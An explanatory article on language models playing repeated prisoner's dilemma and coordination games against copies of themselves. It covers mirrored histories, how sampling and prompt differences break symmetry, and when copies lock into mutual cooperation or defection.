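# Mirrored histories and lock-in when a language model repeatedly plays itself

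## What happens when a language model plays a repeated game against itself?

A language model is a program that continues a text prompt by computing how probable each possible next piece of text is and drawing one. It can play a game if the prompt gives the rules and asks for a move. In self-play, two instances of the same model play each other with equivalent prompts. In machine learning, "self-play" can also mean that a program improves by training against itself, but the games described here involve no training, so the model stays the same from the first round to the last.

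Such games are partly a stand-in for real use. People now run language models as agents, which carry out tasks on someone's behalf. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues point out in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) that the agents in one system are often copies of a single model, with separate prompts and no shared memory. Two of these copies may have to deal with each other. The experiments reduce that situation to one of the smallest games in which two parties can help or exploit each other, and repeat it.

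### The prisoner's dilemma, once and many times

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950 at the RAND Corporation. Two players choose at the same time, without talking, whether to cooperate or defect. The usual payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0 points. In each cell below, the first number is the payoff for the player whose moves label the rows.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
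|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns more whatever the other player does: 5 points instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. The other player can reason the same way, so both defect and earn 1 point each, when they would have earned 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone.

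When the game is repeated, a player can reward or punish the other's earlier moves and so induce cooperation later, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains. Suppose the other player cooperates until the first defection and then always defects, and the game continues after each round with probability δ. Cooperating throughout earns an average of 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ). Defecting from the start earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for an average of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation does at least as well when δ is 1/2 or more. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) uses prompts with a stated 70% chance of another round. At that probability, steady cooperation earns 10 points on average and immediate defection about 7.3.

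However, nothing here forces the players to cooperate. A player who cooperates against an opponent who always defects loses a point each time and gains nothing, so two players who always defect have no reason to change. Game theory therefore allows both mutual cooperation and mutual defection. A third possibility, in which the players take turns exploiting each other, is worse than mutual cooperation because each player averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3.

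If the players know which round is last, a calculating player defects in that round because defection can have no later consequences. Defection in the round before then has no consequences either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, tested whether models reason this way by telling Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B that a game would last exactly ten rounds. Only GPT-5 defected in the last round, and no model defected earlier.

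### How the past gets into the prompt

In each round, a short program writes two prompts, one for each player, and sends them to the model in separate calls. It waits for both answers before calculating the points. Neither prompt contains the other player's current choice, so the moves count as simultaneous even if one reply arrives first. The model retains nothing between calls, so each prompt must include anything the player is meant to know about earlier rounds.

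The prompt that Pal and colleagues used for full games is typical. It opens with the rules and the four payoffs, and states that the two players decide "without knowing what the other will choose". The moves are called L and R so that their names don't reveal which one is cooperative. The prompt then lists what "you" and "the other agent" chose in each past round and how many points each received. It ends with an instruction to answer with a single letter. The second copy of the model gets the same text, except that the two moves in each past round are swapped.

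Other experimenters vary the details:

- Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, compresses the record to pairs of letters, the player's own move first, and randomises which letter means cooperation.
- *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) describes a version in which the earlier rounds reach the model as a series of chat messages instead of a list inside one prompt.
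- Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, ran games of 50 rounds with the moves openly named Cooperate and Defect. Their template also gives the player a seat label, such as "Player A", so the two copies' prompts are equivalent without matching letter for letter.

None of these repeated-game prompts mentions that the opponent is a copy of the model. They call it "another agent", "another player" or "an opponent". Sinishaw and colleagues told each model that its counterpart was the same model, but their games lasted only one round.

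A language model draws its answer at random, and a setting called temperature controls how far it strays from its most probable answer. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos sampled at 0.7, and Tirapongprasert and colleagues at 0.6. At zero the model should always give its most probable answer, but in practice its play can still vary. When Pal and colleagues set Gemini 2.5 Pro to zero and asked it 50 times for an opening move, it cooperated 41 times. It therefore makes sense to describe a model by its policy, the rule that gives the probability of each move for every history it may see. Two copies of a model have the same policy but can still draw different moves from it.

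### Two records of one game

In a three-round game where the copies always make the same move, both might cooperate (C) in the first two rounds and defect (D) in the third.

| Round | Record in copy 1's prompt | Record in copy 2's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | You chose C, the other chose C | You chose C, the other chose C |
| 2 | You chose C, the other chose C | You chose C, the other chose C |
| 3 | You chose D, the other chose D | You chose D, the other chose D |

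Each copy has 7 points, and the two records match word for word. In a second game, copy 2 defects one round earlier, while copy 1 is still cooperating.

| Round | Record in copy 1's prompt | Record in copy 2's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | You chose C, the other chose C | You chose C, the other chose C |
| 2 | You chose C, the other chose D | You chose D, the other chose C |
| 3 | You chose D, the other chose D | You chose D, the other chose D |

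Copy 1 now has 4 points and copy 2 has 9. In both games, swapping the moves of "you" and "the other" in one copy's record produces the other copy's record. Such records are called mirrored histories, and any two-player game produces them. In the first game, unlike the second, the swap changes nothing because the players made the same move in every round. This is called a symmetric history. Three rounds of mutual defection would be just as symmetric.

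Round 2 of the second game is a split round, in which one player cooperates and the other defects. A single split round ends the symmetry, and if the prompt lists the whole game, the two copies are given different histories from then on. If the prompt lists only the latest round, both copies would be given the same line again after round 3 above.

Lock-in is a long run of mutual cooperation or mutual defection that the players' policies seldom end. For example, if each copy independently cooperates with probability 0.99 after a round of mutual cooperation, the chance that both do so is about 0.98, and a cooperative run lasts around 50 rounds on average. If that probability is 0.8 for each copy, the average drops below three rounds, which is too short to count as lock-in.

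One game that Tirapongprasert and colleagues describe in detail, between two copies of Google's Gemma 3 12B, ended in the worse kind of lock-in, mutual defection. The copies cooperated for a few rounds, until one defected in round 6 to "probe the opponent's strategy". They then retaliated out of step, with one copy returning to cooperation while the other was still punishing. By round 20 both had concluded that the other was unlikely to return to cooperation, and they defected without a break until the game stopped at round 30. Unlike in most other games, the experimenters reversed each intended move with a probability of 10%, to imitate a player who sometimes makes a move by mistake.

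### A shorthand for policies

A complete policy has to cover every possible history, and because each round has four possible outcomes, there are more than a million histories after ten rounds. Game theorists often simplify this by using memory-one strategies, which depend only on the last round. Such a strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each of the outcomes CC, CD, DC and DD. The player's own move comes first, so CD means "I cooperated and the other player defected", and the other player records the same round as DC. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* adds a fifth probability for the opening round, which has no earlier round to react to.

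Setting every probability to 0 or 1 gives sixteen possible strategies, and *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* lists them all in a table. A handful have names that recur in research on language models. The five below all start by cooperating.

| Strategy | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
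| Win-stay lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | *q* | 1 | *q* |
| Forgiver | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Tit-for-tat copies the other player's last move. Grim trigger cooperates until a player defects, then always defects. Win-stay lose-shift repeats its move after a win (3 or 5 points) and switches after a loss (0 or 1). Generous tit-for-tat is tit-for-tat, except that it cooperates after a defection with a small probability *q*.

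Forgiver, the least familiar of these strategies, answers a defection with one defection of its own and then offers cooperation again, even if the other player has meanwhile defected a second time. Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013) named it in *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*. They studied a game in which the players take turns, so their results for Forgiver may not apply to games with simultaneous moves.

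A real model's strategy can match one of these rows or fall between them. Pal and colleagues told models that the previous round had ended in one of the four outcomes and asked for the next move, 50 times per outcome. Claude Sonnet 4 cooperated 50, 0, 50 and 50 times, which matches Forgiver exactly. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 50, 13, 49 and 28 times, or (1, 0.26, 0.98, 0.56), which loosely resembles generous tit-for-tat. A model that sees more of the past may use it, so four numbers may not fully describe its strategy. When the prompt included the last two rounds, Claude Sonnet 4 defected even after mutual cooperation if the other player had exploited it in the round before that.

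When two copies have a symmetric history, only CC and DD can occur, so only the first and last columns of the table matter. The pair keeps cooperating if the first number is close to 1, and keeps defecting if the last is close to 0. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger meet both conditions. Win-stay lose-shift and Forgiver meet only the first, since each returns to cooperation one round after mutual defection.

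### The claim

This section examines the claim that two copies of a model settle into lasting mutual cooperation or mutual defection, and seldom into a lasting mixture of cooperation and defection. In a mixture, the copies might take turns exploiting each other, one might exploit the other every round, or their moves might never settle.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos report perhaps the clearest case of lock-in. They asked the models to answer without reasoning first, and repeated each 50-round game at least ten times. Copies of Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B cooperated in every round of every repetition. Copies of the much smaller Llama-3-8B, playing with the same rules and payoffs, cooperated in about one round in fifty.

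The pattern disappeared when the same researchers presented the game as a neutral task and replaced the words Cooperate and Defect with Circle and Square. With these changes, average cooperation was between 36% and 72% for all four models.

An average like that is ambiguous, because half the games might lock into cooperation and the other half into defection. Copies of Llama-3-70B cooperated 52% of the time, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points between repetitions. If each game had been all cooperation or all defection, the standard deviation would have been near 50, so most of the mixing must have happened within single games. The claim therefore holds for some models under some prompts. Determining whether it holds for a given pair requires the round-by-round sequence of moves, because an overall cooperation rate, such as the 71.5% that Affonso reports for Claude Opus 4.6,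 is not enough.

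## Why do two copies keep making the same move, and what parts them?

Suppose first that the model's policy is deterministic, so a given record always produces the same move, and that the two copies' prompts are identical apart from the record of past rounds. The copies then make the same move in every round, by induction.

Both copies start round 1 with an empty record. The same policy applied to the same record gives the same move, for example C. Each record then gains the line "You chose C, the other chose C", so the records are still identical when the next round starts. The same reasoning applies to every later round, so the copies match each other's moves until the game ends.

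The proof holds for any deterministic policy, whether or not the prompt reveals that the opponent is a copy. It rules out split rounds, so neither copy can exploit the other. The copies can still change their moves over time, but only together. For example, two copies that defect only in an announced last round, as GPT-5 did, go from mutual cooperation to mutual defection without a split round.

For a deterministic memory-one strategy, the opening move and the responses to CC and DD settle the whole game.

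| Move after CC | Move after DD | What the two copies do |
|---|---|---|
| C | D | Repeat their opening move throughout |
| C | C | Cooperate from round 2 onwards |
| D | D | Defect from round 2 onwards |
| D | C | Alternate between CC and DD |

The first three patterns are lock-in and the fourth is not, so copies can match in every round without locking in.

### An older result about identical machines

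Computer scientists met the same problem when they tried to program identical processors to choose a leader. Exactly one processor has to become leader, but none has a name or number that sets it apart. Dana Angluin proved in 1980 that no single deterministic program can do this in rings of every size. Itai and Rodeh, in *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, describe her argument for a ring of four, where processors on opposite sides are always in the same state. If one of them becomes leader, the one opposite does too, so the ring either ends up with two leaders or never finishes.

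Boldi, Shammah and colleagues, in *Symmetry Breaking in Anonymous Networks*, discuss an even smaller case, two processors joined by a single link. If both act at every tick of a common clock, no deterministic algorithm can make one the leader. If only one acts at a time, an algorithm can, because the order in which they act already distinguishes them. The prisoner's dilemma resembles the first situation because both players move simultaneously.

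Itai and Rodeh's remedy is to give each processor its own source of random numbers. In their simplest algorithm, each of two processors becomes a candidate with probability 1/2. If exactly one does, it becomes the leader, and otherwise both try again. Half of all attempts succeed, so the processors need two attempts on average. The random numbers have to be private because, as Zhang, Combes and Yang (2026) point out in *Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels*, a shared random number leaves identical agents as alike as before. Their examples of such agents include copies of one AI model that start from the same prompt.

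Processors that need to choose a leader benefit from anything that makes them differ. Randomness may not help two copies playing a prisoner's dilemma, because making their moves differ can end a run of mutual cooperation.

### When the moves are random

Language models usually sample their answers, which breaks the proof at the step from record to move. Two copies with the same record have the same probability of cooperating, *q*, but each copy's answer comes from a separate call with its own random draws. Once the history is fixed, one copy's draw gives no information about the other's. Both cooperate with probability *q*² and both defect with probability (1 − *q*)², so the probability that they match is

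*q*² + (1 − *q*)².

The remaining probability, 2*q*(1 − *q*), is the chance of a split round. Ten straight rounds of mutual cooperation require twenty cooperative draws, which have probability *q*²⁰ if *q* stays constant.

| *q* | Copies match | Copies split | Ten unbroken rounds of mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | about one in a million |
| 0.8 | 68% | 32% | 1% |
| 0.95 | 90.5% | 9.5% | 36% |
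| 0.99 | 98% | 2% | 82% |
| 0.999 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 98% |

Two players who each cooperate 95% of the time have only about a one in three chance of getting through ten rounds without a defection. The matching formula gives the same result for *q* and 1 − *q*, so two copies that each cooperate 5% of the time also match in 90.5% of rounds, nearly always by both defecting. To keep matching, copies need a policy that picks one move almost every time, as well as an identical record.

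Copies of Llama-3-70B cooperated 52% of the time in the neutrally worded games, which shows how much the first condition matters. If the model's probability of cooperating stayed near that figure from round to round, two copies would have made the same move only about half the time, even though they were the same model with equivalent prompts.

Even at temperature zero, a model's move can vary. Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated in 41 of 50 opening moves, which gives an estimated *q* of about 0.82. Two copies would therefore make different first moves in about 30% of games.

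The formula's smallest value is one half, at *q* = 0.5, so two copies with the same record can match every time but differ at most half the time.

The copies' moves can be correlated across many games even if each copy draws its move independently in every round. Suppose half of all games have settled into cooperation, where each copy cooperates with probability *q* = 0.99, and the other half into defection, where *q* = 0.01. Each copy then cooperates in half of all rounds. Two unrelated players with that cooperation rate would match 50% of the time, but the copies match 98% of the time because both respond to the history of their shared game. To test whether the draws are independent, an experimenter has to compare moves made in response to the same history.

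### A chain with three states

Let *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* be the probabilities that a memory-one strategy cooperates after CC, CD, DC and DD. These probabilities describe the whole course of a game between copies. After mutual cooperation both copies use *a*, and after mutual defection both use *d*. After a split round, the copy that cooperated uses *b* and the copy that defected uses *c*.

The two copies have the same policy, so it doesn't matter which one defected. The game therefore has three states: mutual cooperation, a split and mutual defection. The table gives the probability of each state in the next round.

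| This round | Next round CC | Next round split | Next round DD |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CC** | *a*² | 2*a*(1 − *a*) | (1 − *a*)² |
| **Split** | *bc* | *b*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *b*)*c* | (1 − *b*)(1 − *c*) |
| **DD** | *d*² | 2*d*(1 − *d*) | (1 − *d*)² |

This is a Markov chain, because the next state depends only on the present one. The first row also describes the opening round if *a* is replaced by the opening probability of cooperation. In the middle row's split entry, *b*(1 − *c*) is the chance that the same copy exploits the other again, and (1 − *b*)*c* is the chance that they swap places.

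For example, the answers that Pal and colleagues collected from Llama 3.3 70B give *a* = 1, *b* = 0.26, *c* = 0.98 and *d* = 0.56. In the chain, two copies that have just cooperated keep cooperating. After a split round, they both cooperate with probability 0.25, split again with probability 0.73 and both defect with probability 0.01. After mutual defection, the three probabilities are 0.31, 0.49 and 0.19.

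The 1 in that list comes from 50 cooperative answers out of 50. A model whose true probability of cooperating was 0.94 would still give 50 cooperative answers in a row nearly one time in twenty, and two copies of it would leave mutual cooperation after fewer than nine rounds on average. Fifty answers are therefore too few to distinguish permanent cooperation from cooperation that soon ends.

In the chain, if *a* is 0.95, both copies defect in the round after mutual cooperation only 0.25% of the time, while only one defects 9.5% of the time. A cooperative run therefore nearly always ends with one copy defecting alone, unless something in the record makes both change at once, as the announced last round did for GPT-5.

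The chain is exact only if the policy depends on the last round alone. A model given the whole record may become more or less cooperative as a run gets longer, so *a* may change. After a split, its copies may use different probabilities even when they made the same move in the last round.

### How often one model agrees with itself

A researcher can see how certain a model's choice is by sending the same prompt many times and comparing the replies. Foster (2026) did this in *Do Language Models Mix?* with matching pennies, a game in which one player, Row, wants both choices to match and the other, Column, wants them to differ. Each choice was made once, with no history. The models were Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

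Matching pennies is a demanding test because a predictable player loses to an opponent who has learned the pattern. Foster made one of Row's prizes 2, 4 or 8 times a base amount. In equilibrium, Row still chooses each action half the time, because Column's prizes stay the same and Row's choices must leave Column with nothing to gain by favoring either action. Two players in Row's position should therefore choose the same action half the time.

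When the models reasoned before answering, two replies from one model in Row's position agreed at least 83% of the time in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and prize. The exception was Gemini 3.8 Flash at the middle prize, with 57%. The matching formula converts 83% agreement to a probability of about 0.91 of choosing one action, and 57% to about 0.69. These conversions are rough because Foster averaged the agreement over several versions of each prompt.

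Agreement ranged more widely in Column's position. At the middle prize, it was 57% for GPT-6 Luna and 100% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, both with reasoning. Equilibrium play would give 62.5%, because Column would choose one action a quarter of the time and the other three quarters of the time, and 0.25² + 0.75² = 0.625.

In Row's position, reasoning made two of the models' answers more consistent, even though sampling a long text before choosing could have made them more varied. Nemotron's replies agreed 54% to 55% of the time when it answered immediately and 94% to 100% when it reasoned. Qwen3.8's agreement rose from a range of 60% to 77% without reasoning to 99% with it. Gemma 4's replies already agreed at least 97% of the time without reasoning.

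Foster read a sample of the reasoning and found that the models often worked out the equilibrium correctly and then argued for a single action. All 16 Gemma 4 replies in the sample did so. One described equilibrium play as flipping a coin, then continued, "But since I have to pick one".

The effect of temperature also depended on the model. When Qwen3.8 answered immediately, it chose the less common action in 9% of replies to a typical prompt at a temperature of 0.25, and in 31% at 1.25. For Gemma 4, that share rose only from 1.5% at 0.25 to 6.9% at 1.5. The same temperature can therefore lead two copies of one model to choose different moves much more often than two copies of another.

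A record of earlier choices can also make the next choice more predictable. In a separate task without an opponent, Foster told the models to choose between two options ten times in a row, giving each option a probability of one half, and showed them their previous choices. Five of the six models switched options in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each option, though independent draws would give that split in only about a quarter of sequences. Two copies with the same record could follow this fairly regular alternation in step.

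These results help explain how copies can make the same move for many rounds while sampling at an ordinary temperature. In many situations, a model's random draws affect its wording more than its decision. The results don't give the value of *q* for a prisoner's dilemma, where the payoffs and the record are different.

### Choices that depend on shared text

A model's choices can look random over many prompts even when each prompt nearly determines the answer. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, showed this with groups of four calls to one model. Each call decided separately whether to participate in a group task, and the group did better the closer the participating share came to one third. The prompt didn't ask for random choices. If four players each participate independently with probability 1/3,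 all four make the same choice in about 21% of groups, since (1/3)⁴ + (2/3)⁴ is 0.21.

In one condition, all four prompts contained the same random identifier, a long string of digits and letters with no bearing on the task. All four copies made the same choice in 91% of groups for GPT-6 Sol and 88% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Both models tended to treat the identifier as a number and participate if it was less than a third of the largest possible value. Each model participated about a third of the time across many identifiers, but its choice for any one identifier was nearly certain.

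When each copy had its own identifier, the groups came about as close to the target as independent players would. When the prompts had no identifier, GPT-6 Sol's copies were unanimous in 39% of groups, near the 33% expected from independent draws. Identical prompts therefore made its copies agree unusually often only when they included a shared identifier. The effect was weak in GPT-6 Luna, whose copies were unanimous in 33% of groups with a shared identifier.

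Ezaki and colleagues also told the copies to choose randomly and independently. This instruction doesn't make the choices independent if the copies all base them on the same text. With a shared identifier, 61% of GPT-6 Sol groups and 69% of Gemini 3.8 Flash groups were still unanimous, compared with the 18% and 40% that independent draws would give.

If two copies have made the same move in every round of a repeated game, the history is also text that they share. If a model's choice depends on details of that history, its copies can match more often than its overall cooperation rate suggests. Once the copies make different moves in a round, their histories differ, which could make their later choices diverge, as private identifiers did.

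### Errors, seats and the order of the options

Errors imposed by the experimenter, as well as sampling, can lead two copies to make different moves. This happens even with deterministic copies, because the errors change the moves after the policy has produced them. Tirapongprasert and colleagues, for example, reversed each intended move with a probability of 10%. At that rate, two copies that always intend to cooperate make different moves in 18% of rounds, and the chance that both cooperate in ten straight rounds is 12%.

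The proof depends on the prompts being identical apart from the record. But one prompt may say "Player A" and the other "Player B", or the two may list the options in different orders or assign different roles. The copies then apply the same policy to different inputs and may make different moves, though the model may also respond to both prompts in the same way.

The order in which the options are listed can determine which one a model chooses. At the lowest prize in Foster's game, the two actions are equally attractive to Row, and Gemma 4 with reasoning chose the action listed first in all 1,440 of its replies. Two copies would therefore have made the same move whenever they saw the same order, and different moves otherwise. Foster used each order equally often, so Gemma 4 chose each action half the time and seemed to be choosing at random.

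When the payoffs favoured one action, the order made little difference to most of the models that reasoned, so it may matter less in a prisoner's dilemma where the model has a clear preference. But varying the order separately for each copy to cancel out this bias also removes the symmetry within each game. Both copies have to see the same order to preserve that symmetry.

### Copies that have to choose differently

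The clearest tests of what makes copies choose differently come from tasks in which they fail if they make the same move. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) built such an environment, DivvyBench. In one scenario, two copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B have ten steps to collect eight coloured balls. In each step, both choose a ball at the same time, without exchanging messages. In the competitive setting, a copy gets a ball only if the other chose a different one. In the cooperative setting, both have to choose the same ball.

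At temperature zero, the copies never completed the competitive task. Reasoning from the same scene, both chose the same ball and collided. After seeing that the step had failed, both revised their choice in the same way and collided again. The same induction applies here, with a failed step in place of a round of mutual cooperation or defection.

Yuan and colleagues then called one copy "Leader" and the other "Follower". This made their prompts different, but the copies still failed every time. The labels didn't show which balls belonged to which copy, and both copies kept choosing as if they had no labels.

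Randomness only partly helps the two copies choose different balls. If both draw from the same distribution over *K* balls, the probability that they match is the sum of the squared probabilities, which is at least 1/*K*. With eight balls, they therefore choose different ones with a probability of at most 7/8. Each success removes two balls, so the best possible chance of finishing in four steps is 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or about 27%. This limit applies to every model and temperature, as long as the copies share a distribution. The ten-step budget allows some collisions, but each one uses up a step.

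The copies might also avoid making the same move by predicting each other's choices, but both can make the same prediction. If each expects the other to take the red ball, both choose the blue one. When Yuan and colleagues prompted the copies to predict each other, at a temperature of 0.7, the copies completed 73% of competitive episodes, up from 41% with ordinary reasoning, though only about 30% of their predictions were right. In the cooperative setting, more than 90% of the predictions were right, but success fell from 97% to 87%.

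In the method that worked best, which Yuan and colleagues call Theory of Scene, each copy plans for the whole team. It first determines whether the situation already divides the work and whether each target needs one agent or both. It then divides the targets between the two roles and takes its own share. For example, both copies might put the balls in the same order and assign alternate balls to the leader and the follower. Because the copies reason alike, they arrive at the same plan, and their different roles give them different parts of it.

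The next table shows how often copies completed the task with this method at temperature zero, over 150 episodes for each entry.

| What distinguishes the copies | Competitive setting | Cooperative setting |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.7% | 100% |
| The labels "A0" and "A1" | 92.7% | 100% |
| The labels "Leader" and "Follower" | 100% | 100% |

Giving the copies different labels, which adds one bit of information, was therefore enough when their reasoning used the difference. At temperature zero, copies had little success with labels and ordinary reasoning, or with the new reasoning and no labels. Raising the temperature to 0.7 increased the unlabelled copies' success rate to only 12.7%.

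DivvyBench also shows how strongly the order of a list can affect copies. Yuan and colleagues tested two copies with ordinary reasoning and role labels, and reversed the list of targets for one of them. Success rose from 41% to 95% in the competitive setting and fell from 97% to zero in the cooperative one. Each copy tended to choose the first target on its own list, so the reversal led them to different targets even when they needed to agree.

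Copies of some models collide more often than copies of others. With ordinary reasoning, role labels and a temperature of 0.7, copies of GPT-OSS-20B completed 93% of competitive episodes, compared with 49% for Gemma-4-26B and 45% for Qwen3.5-9B. Two different models may also collide, since both can tend to choose the same target. When Gemma-4-26B replaced one copy of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the success rate rose only from 41% to 53%.

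Sinishaw and colleagues found a similar contrast in one-round games where each model was told that it was playing a copy of itself. On their scale, −1 is the worst joint result, 0 is the equilibrium without coordination and 1 is the best joint result. Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 4B scored below −0.5 in games that reward the two copies for choosing differently, but above 0 in games that reward them for choosing the same. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 when it had to choose differently from its copy.

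Sinishaw and colleagues attribute the failures to the lack of a signal or player number that could break the tie. GPT-5.6 Luna's high score is hard to reconcile with a complete lack of such a signal, because copies that share one distribution should score close to 0 at best. The experimenters queried the copies as Players 1 and 2, and the model may have used that or another difference between the prompts.

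### Letting an accident decide

Two copies that start out identical can still use a chance event to divide the roles. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026) demonstrated this with trained agents that are not language models. Two agents with a shared policy earned a reward only if they chose different actions. The methods without private random numbers succeeded about half the time, which is the limit for two draws from one distribution. In the paper's proposed method, each agent drew a random number and shared it with the other. The agents could then act according to which number was higher, and they succeeded every time.

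Repeated play can also separate the two copies without any messages. Zhang and colleagues describe a simple rule called musical chairs, in which each player tries options at random until it finds one that nobody else has chosen, and then keeps it. With two players and two options, this takes two attempts on average. The players first choose different options by chance, but both can see the result and repeat their choices.

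Economists have studied such accidents for longer. Haller and Crawford (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, analysed repeated games in which the players have identical preferences but several equally good ways to coordinate. At first, neither player knows which way the other will choose, which limits how well they can coordinate. A successful round can then serve as a precedent, an obvious pattern for both to follow. In some of their examples, the players occasionally begin with a dominated move, one that is worse than some alternative whatever the partner does, in the hope of creating a useful precedent.

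A precedent helps only if the players use it. In the competitive setting of DivvyBench, copies that tried to predict each other were right in 34% of first steps, when there was no history, and in 31% of later steps, when they could see each other's past choices.

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the first round in which two copies make different moves also gives them different histories, because one has now exploited the other. Their next moves depend on how the policy responds to each side of that round. Under tit-for-tat, for example, the exploited copy defects next and the other cooperates, and their moves keep differing until sampling or an error changes one of them. A deterministic policy, which makes copies with identical histories play the same move, can therefore keep their moves different just as reliably after a split.

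## Which outcome do copies settle on, and how firmly?

Two copies tend to match because they share a policy, but whether they match by cooperating or by defecting depends on the model and the prompt. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos varied both in their 50-round games, using Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B. They ran each version of the game 15 times with copies of Llama-3-8B and 10 times with copies of each larger model.

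Their prompt tells each copy that it is "a rational agent" whose goal is to maximise its own total payoff. The prompt also names the game as the prisoner's dilemma and states that both players defect in the Nash equilibrium, although both would do better if they both cooperated. It then gives the payoffs and the record of past rounds.

### Measuring a whole game with one number

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos summarise each game by its distance from the Nash equilibrium, in which both players always defect. Suppose one copy cooperated in a share *x* of the rounds and the other in a share *y*. The first copy's frequencies of cooperating and defecting are (*x*, 1 − *x*), compared with (0, 1) in equilibrium, and the second copy's are (*y*, 1 − *y*). The straight-line distance between the observed frequencies and the equilibrium is

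√(2*x*² + 2*y*²).

If the two copies cooperate equally often, this is simply 2*x*.

| What the copies do over 50 rounds | Distance |
|---|---|
| Both always defect | 0 |
| Each cooperates once | 0.04 |
| Each cooperates in half the rounds | 1 |
| One always cooperates, the other always defects | 1.41 |
| Both always cooperate | 2 |

The measure does not depend on the order of the moves. The distance could be 1 if the copies chose at random, took turns exploiting each other, or cooperated for 25 rounds and then defected for 25, but only the last of these games contains lock-in.

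### Answers without reasoning

In the simplest version, the prompt asks for a one-word answer. Copies of the three larger models reached a distance of 2 in every game, so each model made 1,000 moves without defecting, which is much stronger evidence of stability than 50 separate answers. If a model's average probability of cooperating were 0.997, it would make 1,000 cooperative moves in a row only about 5% of the time. Even at that probability, a run of mutual cooperation would last about 167 rounds on average.

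Copies of Llama-3-8B had a mean distance of 0.045, or about one cooperative move by each copy per game. The models also differed at temperature zero, where the distances were 2 for the larger models and 0.04 for Llama-3-8B.

The larger models' copies never had to respond to a defection, so these games show how stable their cooperation is when nothing disturbs it. All three models defected in most rounds when their opponent was Llama-3-8B.

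Copies can also hold firmly to an alternating pattern. In matching pennies at temperature zero, copies of Llama-3-70B made the same choice as each other and switched it every round, as did copies of Qwen2.5-72B. Player A, who wins when the choices match, won all 50 rounds, although Player B's prompt showed that it needed to choose differently from Player A.

### What reasoning changes

Two other versions of the prisoner's dilemma changed only the last line of the prompt. One asked the model to think step by step before answering. The other told the model that it "may reason privately" and that its opponent wouldn't see the reasoning. The table gives the mean distance and the standard deviation between games.

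| Model | One-word answer | Step-by-step reasoning | Private reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.04 ± 0.01 | 0.04 ± 0.05 | 0.43 ± 0.10 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.01 | 0.93 ± 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.00 ± 0.00 | 0.44 ± 0.75 | 0.84 ± 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.00 ± 0.00 | 0.29 ± 0.29 | 1.34 ± 0.54 |

Step-by-step reasoning moved copies of Llama-3-70B from constant cooperation to almost constant defection. The players and the payoffs were the same, so neither can explain which outcome the copies settled on. (A later passage in the paper calls the distance of 0.00 "full cooperation", but under the paper's own definition it means constant defection.)

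One possible explanation is that the models used their reasoning to follow the prompt's statement that both players defect in equilibrium. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos removed that statement only in tests with one-word answers, so they can't rule out this explanation.

### What the spread between games shows

The standard deviation helps to show whether a mean distance of 0.84 comes from ten similar games or from a mixture of opposite ones. For numbers between 0 and 2 with mean *m*, it can't exceed √(*m*(2 − *m*)), and it reaches that limit only if every number is 0 or 2. (The usual correction for a sample of ten raises the limit by about 5%.)

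| Model and prompt | Mean | Standard deviation | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, private reasoning | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, step by step | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, private reasoning | 1.34 | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| Llama-3-70B, private reasoning | 0.93 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, step by step | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| Llama-3-8B, private reasoning | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.82 |

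Qwen2.5-32B is close to the limit with both kinds of reasoning. With private reasoning, four games near 1.94 and six near 0.11 would produce almost exactly the reported figures.

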